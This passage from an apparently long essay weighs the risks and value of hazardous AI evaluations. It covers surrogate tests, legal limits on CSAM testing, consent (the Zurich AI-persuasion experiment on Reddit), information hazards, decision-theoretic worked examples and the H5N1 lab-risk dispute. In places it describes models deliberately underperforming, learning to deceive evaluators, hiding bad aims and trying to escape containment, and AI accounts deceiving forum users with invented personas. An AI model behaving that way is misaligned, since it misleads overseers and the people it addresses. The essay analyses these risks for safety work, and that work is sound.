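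Measuring a model's full ability is also difficult, because the model may fail due to a poor prompt or missing tools, or may deliberately underperform. Clymer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations of the proxy task, and treat continued failure as strong evidence that it lacks the ability. They admit that this failure could still mislead, for example if the model can do the task only by a method that the demonstrations don't include.

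Full-strength testing also brings back some of the hazard because, even when the task is harmless, evaluators may need to run it on a dangerous version of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Defenders of surrogates reply that a conservative threshold can partly make up for the difference between the proxy and the real danger. In the invented example, the developer could require scores below 25% instead of 40%, to allow for attackers who use the model more skilfully than the evaluators did. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds because some people will keep their improvements secret, and because hostile states may have better training data than evaluators. Clymer and colleagues want developers to show a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model can manage only a much easier version, a small improvement is unlikely to make it dangerous.

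It is hard to know how large the margin should be. Better scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on software flaws by far more than the 15 points allowed in the example. A developer who saw only the earlier score would have judged the model safe under either threshold. Lowering the threshold further would produce more false alarms, and a threshold below what non-experts achieve without AI would not be useful. No threshold helps if the necessity condition fails, because a model could then score zero on the proxy and still be dangerous.

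Barnett and Thiergart therefore want developers to keep running these evaluations, but not to use them as evidence of safety unless they can justify the assumptions. Clymer and colleagues are more optimistic about weaker models, for which they think inability arguments can be practical and strong. They expect the arguments to stop working before AI systems can automate half of all cognitive work, since such systems would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. In hacking, the arguments may already have stopped working for some models. After Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network, its developer could hardly argue that the model is unable to help a novice, and would instead have to show that its safeguards are good enough.

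## The case for leaving some tests out altogether

A developer can assume its model is dangerous and prepare for the danger without proving it. The results of further tests of the same ability may then not affect any decision, which is one of five grounds for excluding a hazardous test. The other four are that the output is itself a crime, that the people exposed have not agreed, that the test may create what it is meant to detect, and that the finding would spread dangerous knowledge.

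### When no result would change the decision

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. It was the first product the company classified as "High" for biological risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But earlier models had come close to the High threshold, and this one was slightly more capable. OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model past the threshold even if none looked important alone, so it turned on the safeguards that a High model requires.

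Suppose someone had then proposed a direct test, in which novices used the model to attempt dangerous laboratory work. OpenAI would have kept the safeguards on if the novices had succeeded, and probably even if they had failed, since a more persistent novice or the next model might do better. The test would have been very hazardous and almost worthless for deciding whether to keep the safeguards on.

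OpenAI still ran seven kinds of biology evaluation first, and the results were mixed. ChatGPT agent answered four of ten very hard literature questions correctly, when the earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5, but it did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about laboratory problems in virology. Seven outside experts rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The precautionary classification let OpenAI act on this evidence without running a more dangerous test to settle what it meant. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card repeats the reasoning for gpt-5-thinking. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends the approach to other developers.

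If a developer assumes a model is dangerous instead of testing it, the case for the model's safety depends on its safeguards. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that this was the first time OpenAI had called a system safe because of its safeguards rather than because it lacked dangerous abilities. Someone then has to attack the safeguards to find out whether they work, and a successful attack can produce the dangerous output that the developer hoped to avoid.

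A result that is useless for one decision may matter for another. OpenAI had experts from Signature Science, a national security firm, look for signs that the model could help design new biological threats, which helps determine whether it reaches "Critical", the level above High. The experts rated none of the exchanges Critical, but if they had, the safeguards for High might not have been enough. So before excluding a test on this ground, a developer should check every decision that the result could affect, including whether its precautions are stricter than they need to be. The argument for exclusion is strongest for the last and most dangerous test in a series, when safer tests have already given the developer enough reason to act.

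### When the output is itself a crime

Making a sexual image of a child is itself a crime and may wrong a real child, whereas weapon instructions injure people only if someone acts on them. Containment doesn't solve this problem, because an image made on a disconnected machine is still illegal and deleting it later does not undo the offence.

This rules out the usual way of testing a safeguard, which is to try to make it fail and count the failures. OpenAI could test ChatGPT agent's written replies that way, and found that 85.4% complied with its policy on a set of difficult conversations in the category covering sexual content and minors. If a developer tested an image generator the same way, the tester could be committing a crime each time the safeguard failed.

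The law therefore restricts the people trying to prevent abuse, while offenders ignore it. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies could not test for this ability without breaking the law or running a serious legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such images and has them removed, acted on 426 reports of AI-generated material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. The number of images and videos fell slightly over that period, but the material became more severe.

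In November 2025 the government proposed to let authorised testers check models for this ability. The resulting act, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, became law on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces. Section 111, which deals with testing, came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only lets the Secretary of State create defences through regulations. Under the government's memorandum, Parliament is to approve those regulations in draft. An organisation cannot rely on the new defence until the regulations are in force and the Secretary of State has authorised that organisation.

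The defence would cover testing whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, and whether it could be used to do so. Prohibited material includes sexual images of children, extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent. The minister may attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees. The regulations may also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. When the government announced the proposal, it said that AI and child-safety experts would help design safeguards to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing. Section 111 only permits testing, although the NSPCC, a children's charity, wanted the law to make it compulsory, according to The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing* (2025).

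The same act makes it an offence to make, adapt or possess an image generator for child abuse material, punishable by up to five years in prison. The published text of the act lists this offence as not yet in force. Once in force, it could apply to a developer who fine-tuned an image model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI ran this kind of test for biology with gpt-oss. People who act to prevent or investigate crime have a defence, but they must prove it in court.

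Researchers at Stanford have proposed similar protection in the US. Their "safe harbor" would protect companies from prosecution for testing their own models for this ability (Tech Policy Press, *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*).

Changing the law may be less necessary if evaluators can do without the images. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* suggests that companies test content and behaviour they can lawfully examine. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) evaluates defences that filter a concept out of a model's training data by using a harmless proxy, an image of a child wearing glasses.

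*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) assesses, without generating any images, whether someone has specialised an image model for harmful content. The researchers developed the method on models specialised for adult sexual content, then evaluated it on models specialised for child abuse material. Authorised organisations kept the second set of models throughout, so the researchers never possessed or generated such material.

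This is a strong reply because it answers an important question without committing the crime. It is especially useful to websites that host models uploaded by strangers. But it detects whether someone has specialised a model for abuse, not whether a determined user could get past the safeguards of an ordinary commercial product. Evaluating the method also required authorised organisations to hold the illegal models, so the method reduces the need for legal permission but doesn't remove it.

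### When the people exposed have not agreed

The glasses experiment also raised a problem of consent. Offenders often adapt a model to reproduce a particular child's likeness, so the researchers tested this too, using photographs from a celebrity child's public social media profiles. They believed at the time that publication indicated consent to the photographs being public, but wrote that in hindsight they would ideally have asked the child and a parent.

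An experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich led to a much larger dispute about consent. For about four months, ending in early 2025, they ran AI-operated accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some in the voice of invented people such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model first guessed the recipient's age, gender and politics from earlier posts. Members did not know they were in an experiment, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. A university ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and the researchers later decided not to publish their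 results.

Most members probably suffered little harm, so an objection based only on the amount of harm would be fairly weak. The consent objection is that the researchers used people as subjects without asking them. Those who hold it do not think a valuable finding about persuasion makes up for that, particularly since the benefit goes mostly to others.

The Zurich researchers had a serious reason to conceal their use of AI, since people may behave differently if they know they are arguing with an AI system, and a propagandist could run the same accounts without telling anyone. But Hackenburg and colleagues showed that a persuasion study can keep participants' consent and still hide whether their partner is a person. The Zurich design was more realistic because people were defending opinions they had chosen to post. The team could have kept much of that realism by recruiting forum members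 who agreed in advance to receive some undisclosed AI replies.

Authorisation is the equivalent of consent for a computer system. Security firms attack their clients' networks with written permission, and the same attack without it is generally a crime. Only the owner, or someone acting for the owner, can give it. Anthropic could therefore authorise an attack on its made-up company but not on the real company with the same name, and the same holds for the other outside systems that test agents broke into in 2026.

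Outside researchers reply that owners can use this rule to avoid scrutiny. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), AI companies' usage policies generally prohibit inputs meant to produce undesirable outputs, and violating them also breaches the terms of service, so a red-teamer who tests a public chatbot may lose their account or face legal action. A companion post, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, adds that only a small group of researchers chosen by the companies have legal authorisation, and that existing protections cover research on security but not on safety more generally. *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, explains that outside researchers in the US may also be liable under anti-hacking law.

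This reply is convincing when the test involves only the company's own product, because a company that sells a chatbot to millions of people has a weak claim to choose who may look for faults in it. The reply is much less convincing when the product is an agent and the test involves someone else's server, because the company can promise not to sue the tester but cannot waive the server owner's rights.

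The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes consent a legal condition for some tests. Article 60 applies when a provider tests certain high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, under real-world conditions before putting them on the market. The provider must get the national authority's approval for its test plan, register the test, and normally finish within six months, with one possible six-month extension. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions. Article 61 requires participants' free consent before the test, after they have been told its purpose, length and possible inconvenience. They may withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

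The consent requirement has an exception for law enforcement. A provider may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test does not harm the people involved and the provider deletes their personal data afterwards. This narrow exception rests on the same point the Zurich team made, that asking for consent can spoil a test.

These articles would probably not have covered the Zurich experiment. They concern testing a listed type of system for its intended purpose, while a red team usually looks for what a system does outside that purpose. Evaluators could still adopt the conditions voluntarily. The requirement that effects be reversible would be especially useful because it would exclude any cyber test that might reach an outsider's data.

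### When the test may create what it looks for

Testing whether a model would try to escape may require building one that does. *Improving the safety of AI evals*, which Mckernon wrote for the research group Convergence Analysis based on Shovelain's ideas, lists this as one of six ways evaluations could make AI more dangerous.

- **Learning to deceive:** A model may recognise that it has to pass a test and learn to mislead the evaluators.
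- **Selecting for deception:** Tests may remove models that show their bad aims openly and let through those that hide them.
- **Providing a target:** A test that measures a dangerous ability also tells people, or the model itself, how to improve it.
- **Overconfidence:** A developer may take fewer precautions with a model that has passed, and companies may prefer weak tests that reassure customers.
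- **Using up the tests:** If a model can learn from a test, evaluators who use it too early may not get a reliable result later.
- **Creating the danger:** An adversarial model built for a test may really try to escape.

The post compares the first risk to antibiotic resistance. Bacteria that spread through bands of increasingly concentrated antibiotic can evolve within days to survive a thousand times the dose that would have killed the original population. A series of increasingly difficult tests might teach a model to deceive in the same gradual way.

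The last risk can be compared with one in testing airport security. An airport that hires people to smuggle something past its guards trusts them not to exploit the weaknesses they find, but evaluators cannot assume the same of an AI system whose aims are in doubt. Evaluators may also make the system more capable than they realise, because a test often adds tools, new prompts and infrastructure to an existing model. Critics of research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them raise a similar objection.

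Mckernon and Shovelain advise evaluators to start with cooperative models. They compare this to testing prisoner restraints, which is safer to do first on someone who isn't trying to kill you. For example, evaluators can ask a friendly model to try to escape and see whether the containment holds. If they still need an adversarial model, they should make the model less aligned in small steps and reassess the risk at each step. They should also test a model's alignment before its capabilities, choose tests that catch problems early so that other tests become unnecessary, and build as few misaligned models as possible.

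The post includes several caveats to its advice. A weak model may not attempt escape or deception unless evaluators give it a hostile aim, although a more capable one might try to escape as a means to some other goal. A benevolent model may not try to escape at all unprompted, but evaluators can prompt it to try without giving it harmful plans for afterwards. Prompting a model to be good can have the opposite effect. The post also allows adversarial tests if the precautions are strict enough.

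Of the six risks, creating an adversarial model is the most direct reason not to run a test. Developers can reduce the risk of teaching deception by controlling test records, because a finished model usually keeps nothing from a test unless its developer trains on the results or the transcripts end up in later training data. Overconfidence and selecting for deception are serious problems, but harmless tests can cause them too, so they are reasons to interpret results carefully rather than to exclude hazardous probes in particular. The risk of providing a target is a reason to restrict publication.

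Even there, the advice is hard to follow, because evaluators have to know which models are cooperative. Testing alignment first helps only if a deceptive model would fail the alignment test, and according to the post, such a model may pass. A cooperative model also can't answer every question. If OpenAI had skipped its retraining of gpt-oss, for example, it would have avoided having one dangerous copy for a while, but it would have released the model without knowing what others could turn it into.

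### When the finding would spread dangerous knowledge

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can be dangerous. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, can directly help someone who wants to misuse it. A general idea can be dangerous even without the details, because showing that something is possible encourages others to attempt it. Drawing attention to information can be dangerous even when it is already public. Bostrom's example is an al-Qaeda memo whose writer became interested in biological weapons only because the group's enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make.

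An AI evaluation can create all three hazards. A transcript may contain dangerous instructions, a positive result shows that a model can provide them, and the choice of test suggests which dangers experts take seriously. Evaluators can withhold the transcript fairly easily. OpenAI, for instance, left details of attacks on ChatGPT agent out of its system card so that attackers could not copy them, and some of the biology tests came from private question sets. The general result is harder to hide, since the public can infer roughly what a developer fears when it suddenly adds strict biological safeguards.

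The case for leaving out a test is strongest when the model's success would produce knowledge that nobody had before. The Signature Science experts found that ChatGPT agent could summarise published work but gave no significant help in designing new, feasible threats. If it had produced a workable design, the experts would have had to keep it secret indefinitely. An evaluator who cannot do that should not run the test, even if the model is unlikely to succeed.

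Nuclear weapons make the problem especially clear, because governments classify much of the relevant knowledge. A developer without access to it may be unable to judge whether its model's answers are correct, and if they are, the developer may be holding information it is not supposed to have. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) that it does not run nuclear evaluations itself. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, evaluates the models and gives Anthropic only high-level measurements and guidance. Anthropic does not publish the results.

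This arrangement is a good reply to the argument for exclusion, because a test that is too dangerous for one organisation may be acceptable for another that already holds the secrets and knows how to protect them. It also avoids publishing only reassuring results, which would let outsiders infer bad news from a developer's silence. But outside researchers can't check the agency's work, and the developer has to choose its safeguards partly on evidence it can't see. The approach is also harder to copy in biology, where much of the relevant knowledge is already published.

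### Exclusions that containment can lift, and those it cannot

Better containment can remove the objection when the concern is that a dangerous model or finding might get out. Evaluators could run an adversarial model on isolated machines, delete it afterwards, and limit the results to a few people with security clearance. They could then decide whether to run the test by comparing the information they expect from it with the remaining hazard. Mckernon and Shovelain set the standard at guaranteed containment, which probably no evaluator can honestly claim to meet. Evaluators who accept less than a guarantee need to say how much risk they are accepting.

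A test is not useful if no result would change a decision, even if containment makes it safer. The developer should leave it out until a decision depends on the result.

Exclusions based on rights or law work differently, because making a test less harmful does not remove them. Fewer or politer comments would have made the Zurich experiment less harmful, but the forum's members still would not have agreed to it. People who defend these exclusions do not think a test can make up for the lack of consent by being informative enough. Permission can lift the exclusion, but it has to come from the participants, the owner of the system or, for a criminal offence, the legislature.

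The expected benefits of a test can be a reason to change the law, but that does not mean an individual tester may break the existing law whenever the benefits seem large enough. Critics may argue that a strict rule can harm the people it protects, because offenders may use untested image generators to abuse more children. The UK government accepted this argument when it proposed the testing defence. But an individual tester may have a commercial interest in the result, and the children who might appear in the images have no say in how the benefits are estimated.

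Legal permission also does not settle every question about rights. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found a webpage linking to models built to reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. A minister could authorise an organisation to run one of those models without risk of prosecution, but could not consent on the victims' behalf. Someone who objects on rights grounds might accept an authorised test that depicts no real child but reject one that reproduces a victim's likeness. Section 111 allows ministers to include that distinction in the conditions for testers.

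## Weighing what a test would reveal against the harm it could do

Many hazardous tests are legal and expose only people who have agreed to take part. The evaluator still has to decide whether the information is worth the harm the test might do, which means expressing both in the same units. Decision theory has a standard way to do this.

### What information is worth

Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) applied probability and utility to the economics of sampling. A typical problem is whether a sample is worth its price. Manning's *From inference to choice*, a book chapter on their work, lists the value of information among its key concepts.

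The value of a test's information is the amount by which it reduces the decision-maker's expected loss. Without the test, they choose the option with the lowest expected loss given what they know now. With the test, they choose the best option for each possible result, and their expected loss is the average across those results, weighted by how likely each one is. The value can't be negative, because someone who gets an unhelpful result can still do what they would have done without it.

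*Information Value Theory* (Howard, 1966) illustrates the idea with a company bidding for a contract. The company's own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. The best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would raise the company's expected profit by 1/96, while learning the rival bid would raise it by 27/96. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide as the cost's, but learning the bid is worth 27 times as much because it lets the company control whether it wins. Resolving a large uncertainty may therefore not justify much effort.

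Howard also pointed out that no experiment can be worth more than perfect knowledge. In the bidding example, the company shouldn't pay an accountant more than 1/96 to estimate its costs, however good the accountant is. An evaluator can apply the same limit before designing a test. If a perfect answer would be worth less than the hazard of getting it, no test with that hazard is worth running, however well designed.

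For hazardous tests, the rule is to choose the option with the highest score, which is the value of information minus the test's hazard and the money and time it takes. Running no test is always an option, and it scores zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.2 chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. If the model has it and the developer releases it with basic safeguards, the loss is 100. Strong safeguards prevent that loss but always cost 10, because they annoy legitimate users and are expensive to run. (All of these numbers are invented.)

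Without a test, basic safeguards have an expected loss of 20 and strong safeguards have a loss of 10, so the developer chooses strong safeguards.

A perfect direct test lets the developer use strong safeguards only when they are needed. They are needed a fifth of the time, so the expected loss falls to 2 and the test is worth 8.

Now suppose there is also a harmless surrogate that flags 90% of dangerous models (a sensitivity of 0.9) and clears 80% of safe ones (a specificity of 0.8). There is an 18% chance that the model is dangerous and flagged, and a 16% chance that it is safe and flagged. The developer therefore uses strong safeguards 34% of the time. The surrogate clears the model the other 66% of the time, which includes a 2% chance that the model is dangerous and cleared. A cleared model therefore has about a 3% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it with basic safeguards has an expected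 loss of about 3, compared with 10 for strong safeguards. Overall, the developer expects to lose 3.4 on strong safeguards and 2 on missed dangers, or 5.4 in total. The surrogate is worth 4.6, the difference between this total and the loss of 10 from always using strong safeguards.

The direct test is worth 3.4 more than the surrogate, so if the two cost the same to run, the direct test is better only if its hazard is below 3.4. If the only possible accident would cause a loss of 100, the probability of that accident has to be below 3.4%.

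These averages combine quite different outcomes. Compared with using strong safeguards without testing, the surrogate saves the developer 10 in 64% of cases and makes no difference in 34%. In the remaining 2%, the developer trusts a wrong result and loses 90 more than it would have without the test. When Howard returned to the bidding problem in 1967, he similarly found that the company had a 7/32 chance of ending up worse off if it learned its own cost exactly, even though the information was worth having on average. A developer whose worst case is a catastrophe may reasonably give the 2% more weight than a simple average does.

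A less sensitive surrogate can be worth nothing. Suppose it flags only half of dangerous models. A cleared model would then have a 13.5% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it with basic safeguards would have an expected loss of 13.5. Strong safeguards would be better, at a loss of 10. The developer would therefore use strong safeguards after either result, as it would have done without the test, so it has no reason to run the test.

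With these numbers, the surrogate is useful only if its sensitivity exceeds about 0.64. Raising the original surrogate's sensitivity by one percentage point adds 0.18 to its value, while raising its specificity by one point adds 0.08. The developer should therefore work harder on reducing misses than on reducing false alarms.

The value of a test also depends on what the developer believed beforehand. A perfect test is worth most when the developer puts the chance of danger at 10%, because basic and strong safeguards then have the same expected loss. The test is worth 9 at that point, 4 when the chance is 60%, and 1 when it is 90%.

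### Why information per unit of risk can mislead

*Improving the safety of AI evals* advises seeking more information per unit of risk, which can favour a different test than subtracting hazard from value does. Suppose the direct test has a value of 8 and a hazard of 1, while the surrogate has a value of 4.6 and a hazard of 0.1. The surrogate yields 46 units of value per unit of hazard and the direct test only 8, but the direct test has the larger net benefit, 7 compared with 4.5.

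The ratio is misleading because it doesn't reflect how much information the evaluator gains. A trivial test worth 0.1 with a hazard of 0.001 would have a ratio of 100 and rank above both, although the developer would learn almost nothing from it.

The ratio is more useful for comparing the extra information with the extra hazard. Moving from the surrogate to the direct test adds 3.4 in value and 0.9 in hazard, so it is worthwhile.

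The simple ratio does make sense when an evaluator has a fixed limit on total hazard and many models to check. With a limit of 1, the evaluator could test ten similar but separate models with the surrogate, for a total value of 46, or one model with the direct test, for a value of 8. Running the surrogate ten times on the same model can never be worth more than 8, the value of a perfect answer.

### When a surrogate comes first

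Running the surrogate on every model and the direct test only on those it flags reduces the number of direct tests by about two-thirds, but it may reduce the hazard very little.

Suppose accidents happen only when the model has the dangerous capability. This is roughly true of some cyber tests, since a model that can't break into computers can't accidentally break into one outside the test. Let H be the expected harm from running the direct test on a model that has the capability. Testing every model directly gives an expected harm of 0.2H, and testing only flagged models gives 0.18H. The reduction is only 10% because most of the tests the evaluator avoids are on models without the capability, where no accident would have happened anyway.

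The compromise also loses information, because a dangerous model that the surrogate misses never gets a direct test. This loss lowers the value from 8 to 6.2.

The opposite plan is better. If the surrogate flags the model, the developer uses strong safeguards and stops testing. If the surrogate clears the model, the evaluator runs the direct test to check for a missed danger. The table compares the plans, assuming the surrogate is harmless and ignoring the cost of running the tests.

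| Plan | Expected loss from release | Value of information | Test hazard | Net benefit if H is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surrogate only | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Direct test only | 2 | 8 | 0.2H | 4 |
| Surrogate, then direct test if flagged | 3.8 | 6.2 | 0.18H | 2.6 |
| Surrogate, then direct test if cleared | 3.6 | 6.4 | 0.02H | 6 |

Directly testing the models that the surrogate cleared provides slightly more value than testing the ones it flagged, with a ninth of the hazard. The drawbacks are that the evaluator has to run about twice as many direct tests, and the developer has to keep strong safeguards on some safe models that the surrogate flagged by mistake. A developer whose model has been flagged will probably want a direct test, since a good result would let it remove the expensive safeguards. But direct tests of flagged models are also the most likely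 to cause an accident.

The result assumes that only models with the capability can cause accidents. If the harm comes from something else, such as distress to the people running the test, every direct test is equally hazardous. Testing only flagged models would then reduce the hazard by 66%, and testing only cleared models would reduce it by 34%. The table also assumes that the direct test is perfect, which no real test is. If H is below about 9, testing every model directly is the best plan.

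### Repeated runs and other people's losses

A test that is fairly safe to run once may not be safe to run a hundred times. If each run has an independent chance r of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident in n runs is 1 − (1 − r)^n. AISI's July evaluation used 122 attempts. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one would be about 11%. At 1% per attempt, it would be about 71%.

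Early runs of a test may change the release decision, but later ones mostly make the estimate more precise. The total value of the information can never exceed that of a perfect answer. An evaluator should therefore stop when the information from the next run would be worth less than the run's hazard and cost.

Real runs are often not independent. If a network has an unnoticed route to the internet, every run on it has the same fault. For the same average accident rate, shared faults make a series of runs more likely to cause no accidents, but also more likely to cause several. A long series of safe runs on one network is therefore weaker evidence about a new network than the same number of independent runs would be.

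The rule also gives the wrong answer if the evaluator leaves out harms to other people. Suppose the direct test has a hazard of 5, of which 4 would fall on outsiders. An evaluator that counts only its own share gets a net benefit of 7 and runs the test. The correct figure is 3, which is lower than the 4.6 from a harmless surrogate.

A developer may also make the opposite mistake and skip a test worth running. If it would bear only a tenth of the loss from a dangerous release, it would expect to lose 2 with basic safeguards and 10 with strong ones. Even if it knew for certain that the model was dangerous, strong safeguards would cost it as much as they saved, so it would have no financial reason to run even a perfectly safe test.

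### How far estimates of the hazard can differ

The calculation is easy, but the numbers that go into it can be hard to agree on. Biologists have disagreed about such numbers even with accident records to work from.

Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers wanted to learn whether the virus could start a human pandemic. In 2014 the White House paused new funding for this type of work, often called gain-of-function research, while the government assessed its risks and benefits. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause and gave an illustrative estimate of the risk.

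They started with reports from US laboratories handling dangerous pathogens between 2004 and 2010. Workers in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, had caught four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, which gives at least a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory per year. In models of how such an infection might spread, the chance of it escaping control was between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does this work.

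Lipsitch and Inglesby then estimated that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Their article gives the number of deaths in a pandemic as 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure should probably be 20 million. The lowest stated rates give about 17 million deaths, and a 0.01% chance of 2 million deaths would be an expected toll of 200, not 2,000. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a later ethical analysis, repeats the 2 million in a quotation.

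Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same accident reports and reached a completely different answer. None of the infections had involved a virus, so he put the rate below one in 70,000 per worker per year. He then reduced it for the precautions in his own laboratory:

- a factor of 10 for airtight cabinets, protective equipment and experienced staff who handled animals in pairs
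- a further 65% for vaccination
- a further 80% for antiviral drugs after any possible exposure

For a laboratory with ten workers, this came to less than one infection in a million years. Fouchier also lowered his estimate of the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on, dividing it by 100 for vaccination and treatment, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the virus seemed to spread less well than ordinary flu. He concluded that a worker would catch the virus and pass it on far less often than once in 33 billion years.

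The two estimates of the annual probability differ by a factor of at least three million. Even if a pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, Fouchier's probability would imply at most about 0.04 expected deaths a year. Without the three round factors of 10, 100 and 100, which multiply to 100,000, the 33 billion years would become 330,000.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015) called the factor of 10 arbitrary and objected to how Fouchier had treated the absence of viral infections. When nobody has observed an event in n years, the usual 95% upper limit on its annual rate is 3/n, not 1/n. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that is about 0.15%, close to the 0.2% Lipsitch and Inglesby had started with. The limit should be higher still, because those years include bacterial laboratories and other biosafety levels. They thought vaccination and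 drugs would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, rather than 100 times, and only if someone noticed the infection early and the drugs worked against the altered virus. The original accident rate also came partly from workers who already had vaccines and treatment, so Fouchier had counted some of that protection twice.

Their most important objection was that some mistakes bypass the precautions. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff took dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless. That laboratory's cabinets, vaccines and quarantine plans can't protect people elsewhere. Multiplying the reductions together works only if each precaution still applies when the others have failed, but a single false belief can defeat several at once. Anthropic's name-collision case had a similar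 cause, since the people running the test believed the machine was offline.

This makes the figure of 33 billion years very hard to believe, because somebody would put a sample in the wrong box long before then. But Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories may be a poor guide to an unusually careful one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should give some credit for better precautions. They wanted people with no stake in the outcome to decide how much. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field, with funding from the EU and the US National Institutes of Health.

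Fouchier later answered Klotz's *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (2015) by pointing out that Dutch and US inspectors had audited his facility. He added that many of the objections would apply equally to research on natural pathogens.

The US government commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the firm estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in US research of this kind would cause a pandemic. The chance for one laboratory would be lower, since the estimate covers the whole country, and the top of the range is 50 times the bottom. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), who worked for the firm, later published *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents*.

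Experts also disagreed about the value of the experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby compared them with other flu research that the same money could pay for, rather than with doing nothing. They saw no sign that the H5N1 results had changed policy, since some countries were already stockpiling vaccines. CDC experts had said that they used mutations identified in ferret experiments when deciding to send teams to Cambodia. Information is valuable only if it improves decisions, and Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knew whether it had done so in this case.

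Using ferrets as a surrogate for humans makes both the risk and the benefit harder to judge. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well between people. That makes an accident less dangerous, but it also makes the experiment less informative about a human pandemic. Fouchier replied that the ferret model was still useful for basic research, provided that scientists validated the results before applying them to humans. This is reasonable, but it is a more modest benefit than predicting the next pandemic. An evaluator who argues that an AI test is harmless because its conditions are unrealistic has the same problem, since those conditions also make the test less informative about real use.

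Evaluators can sometimes act without settling a dispute like this, because they only need to know whether the hazard is above or below a threshold. In the worked example, two people who put the chance of an accident at 0.001% and 1% would both choose the direct test over the harmless surrogate. For a possible pandemic, the loss is so large that the choice depends on which estimate is used.

### Seeking information only within a hazard limit

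An evaluator who doesn't trust estimates of the net benefit can first set a limit on the hazard, then look for the most informative test within that limit. Engineers use a method of this kind, called safe Bayesian optimisation, to adjust machines without breaking them. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies it to the settings that control a small flying robot. The engineer starts with settings known to be safe and tries to find better ones without crashing the robot.

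After each trial, a statistical model estimates how every setting would perform and how uncertain that estimate is. The method counts a setting as safe only if even the pessimistic end of its estimated range is acceptable. It then looks at the safe settings that might be the best or might show others to be safe, and tries the one whose performance is most uncertain. The set of safe settings usually grows as results come in, so the engineer can eventually try settings that would have been too risky at the start.

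Raising the dose of a drug is a simpler example, which *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) mentions as a related problem. Suppose side effects must stay below 10 on some scale, a dose of 5 produces at most 6, and each extra unit of dose adds at most 2. Any dose below 7 is safe to try. A dose of 9 might be more informative, but the doctor can't try it until results from lower doses show it is safe.

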